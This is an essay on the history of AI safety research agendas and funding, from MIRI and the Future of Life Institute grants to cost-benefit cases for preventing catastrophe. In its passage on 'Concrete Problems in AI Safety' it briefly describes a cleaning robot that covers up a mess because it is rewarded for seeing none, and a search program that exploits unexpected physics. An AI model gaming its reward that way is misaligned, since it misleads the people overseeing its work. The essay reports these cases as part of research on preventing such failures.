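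Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research would neglect, and that someone would have to solve before trusting an early system to help with the rest. None of these conditions depends on how many galaxies are within reach. They illustrated the need for theory with an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts the designers thought relevant would never have revealed this solution.

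Solomonoff induction, one of Yudkowsky's favourite ideas, did shape the list. It was his standard for a perfect reasoner, and it treats the reasoner as separate from the world it observes. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, so Soares and Fallenstein asked what perfect reasoning would mean for such a machine. They also asked how a machine told to make diamonds, with "diamond" defined as an arrangement of atoms, should pursue that goal after learning that atoms are not the basic units of physics. Tegmark had raised the same difficulty for a goal involving souls.

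Another problem was how a program should choose when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Neither program can affect the other, so standard decision theories based on cause and effect recommend betrayal. But the copies are bound to make the same choice, so they would do better to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that handles such cases. The physicists' picture of a mind as an ideal calculator therefore had a much clearer influence on what MIRI studied than the cosmic endowment did.

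### Ten million dollars from Musk

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research programme that accompanied an open letter published the same month as Musk's gift. The programme ranges from law and economics to checking that software meets its specification and keeping control of a system after it starts to run. Russell and colleagues justified it by the "unprecedented benefits" AI could bring and the pitfalls researchers should avoid, and they rejected the label "anti-AI". The programme was broad enough for later researchers to build on, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda explicitly about human extinction, presents many of its research directions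 as ways of pursuing the 2015 priorities.

In July the Future of Life Institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy supplied roughly $1.2 million of this. The projects included teaching AI systems what people want by letting them observe human behaviour, making systems explain their decisions, and keeping autonomous weapons under human control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new research centre led by Bostrom. The other 36 teams shared about $5.5 million, an average of roughly $150,000 each.

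Musk had read and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the cosmic endowment may have had some influence on his decision. But the book's case for research doesn't depend on it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an admiring review in *Futures*, explains the case through the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and the difficulty of giving a machine safe goals, without mentioning the endowment. Brundage complained that the book offers few specific proposals. For example, Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little guidance on which were which or how to do it.

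The astronomical argument was more prominent among people deciding which cause to support. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, held a conference in San Francisco that summer. EA Global's *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes* (2015) describes Bostrom's talk there as being about the opportunity costs of delayed technological development, the subject of his 2003 paper. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended and complained in Vox that AI had crowded out global poverty. When he objected that nobody knew whether the research would help, people answered with the argument from tiny chances and vast numbers of future lives. Karnofsky had rejected that argument three years earlier, but people evidently still found it persuasive.

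### Open Philanthropy and the cleaning robot

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. He judged causes by how important and neglected they were and by whether money could help. In a post that May, he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Although this was not the probability of a disaster, it was high enough to remove his old worry about betting on tiny chances. Open Philanthropy did care about the long run, since it looked for risks that could permanently worsen humanity's future, but it did not need to estimate how many stars that future might include.

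*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known research agenda of that year, avoids even the subject of superintelligence. It is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. In its running example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase in its way, cover up a mess because its makers reward it for seeing none, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues argued in the introduction that researchers need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents, and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation.

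*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted the problems by cause. Some arise because the goal is wrong, others because checking the robot's work takes too many resources to do often, and others because the robot explores dangerously or meets conditions unlike those in its training. The agenda drew on 170 earlier papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). That paper compares three of the problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that the original categories miss.

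The cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not show why Dario Amodei and his coauthors cared about safety. Amodei had joined the first phone call between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn in 2011, so he knew the older arguments well. Someone motivated by cosmic arguments might still write about cleaning robots, because other AI researchers would take that problem more seriously and could run experiments on it.

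| Document | Cosmic stakes | Some of the work that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute's official purpose, 2000 | Absent | Flare, a programming language for building AI, cancelled in 2003 |
| Karnofsky's critique, 2012 | Mentioned: tiny chances with huge stakes rejected | MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 |
| Beckstead's dissertation, 2013 | Used throughout | Later philosophical work on longtermism |
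| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Not used in the case for its problems | A 2016 method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements |
| Russell and colleagues' priorities, 2015 | Not used | The 37 grants |
| Open Philanthropy's case, 2016 | Humanity's long-term future mentioned | $5.5 million for Russell's new centre at Berkeley; $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Not used | A 2017 method for training AI on people's choices between pairs of its actions, later used in ChatGPT |

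Cosmic arguments seem to have drawn people to AI risk more than they influenced what those people studied. Muehlhauser, Beckstead and many of the effective altruists Matthews met reasoned from the far future. Once people had chosen the cause, they picked problems they could work on with the mathematics or machines available.

The choice of cause had some effect on which problems people studied. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other harm has little reason to study biased lending software, for instance, and more reason to study systems that don't exist yet. But that preference requires only this belief about extinction, which many people hold without calculating how many future lives the stars could support.

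### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023) that the case for prevention doesn't depend on longtermism. Governments already compare the cost of safety rules with the value of the lives they save. Shulman and Thornley thought the same method, applied to people alive today, would justify spending far more to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

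An example with round numbers shows why. Suppose that a set of measures costs the United States $400 billion and lowers the chance that everyone in the country dies by one in 1,000. The country has about 340 million people, so the measures save 340,000 lives on average. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, which gives

340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

This is more than eight times the cost. The measures would still break even if they lowered the risk by only one in 8,500.

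Shulman and Thornley also thought their argument suited democracies better than one based on the far future. They reasoned that if the far future counts for almost everything, the present generation should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never agree to that. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, cites a survey that supports this worry. Respondents discounted lives saved 100 years from now at 8 per cent a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 2,200 saved then.

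Baum accepted the far-future argument but asked how often people need it to justify preventing catastrophes. He reviewed eight kinds of catastrophe and found that nearly all of them could happen soon, so preventing them helps people alive today. Many precautions also have other benefits. An AI designed to be friendly to humanity could help with other social problems, so even people who don't fear AI have a reason to want it. Baum concluded that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future, though he had not calculated the share.

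The weakest part of the cost-benefit argument is its estimate that the risk falls by one in 1,000. Engineers know roughly how many lives a crash barrier saves because cars hit barriers every day, but nobody can observe how much an AI safety grant lowers the risk of extinction. The $10 million value placed on a life also may not apply to a danger that threatens everyone at once, because economists derive it largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. These objections affect the far-future argument at least as much, because it needs the same estimate of how much the risk falls.

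A more important limit appears when safety requires a large sacrifice. Baum's example is giving up a technology altogether, along with its benefits. For AI, these might include cures for diseases that kill people now. He thought sometimes only the far future might justify such a sacrifice. Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only existing people, likewise favours a far shorter wait than his 2003 argument does. Without the cosmic premise, paying for research and testing therefore still makes sense if the risk is substantial, but a ban lasting generations is much harder to defend.

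### The case in 2025 and 2026

Public warnings now concentrate on people alive today. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its stated reasons range from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, with no mention of galaxies. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise describes a stake that readers can understand without a calculation.

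Warnings in this form have reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement's phrase about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which organised that statement, also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

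Bareis and colleagues, who criticize this influence, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support and a habit of describing machines as if they were people. They wanted researchers to pay more attention to who owns AI and how society uses it. But they searched only two academic databases, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. MIRI's agenda was a technical report and *Concrete Problems* was a preprint, so such a search can easily miss the work that guided researchers.

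In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked instead at how people enter the field and what they do there. They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that longtermism, effective altruism and the study of existential risk were foundational to the field. This helps explain how cosmic arguments can matter to a field whose technical papers seldom mention them. A student might choose a career because of the far future and then spend years testing whether a language model gives honest answers. But a study of the community's shared ideas can't show how many members would have chosen differently without those ideas.

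Longtermists still argue from the size of the future, but some now use this argument to say that extinction isn't the only thing that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, disputes the idea that the future will be either close to the best possible or worth almost nothing, because many outcomes in between are possible if different groups divide the resources of space. The values and institutions that people establish this century might also last for a very long time. On this view, preventing a catastrophe is not enough, and people who care about the cosmic endowment should also care about who gets a share of it and what they will want to do with it.
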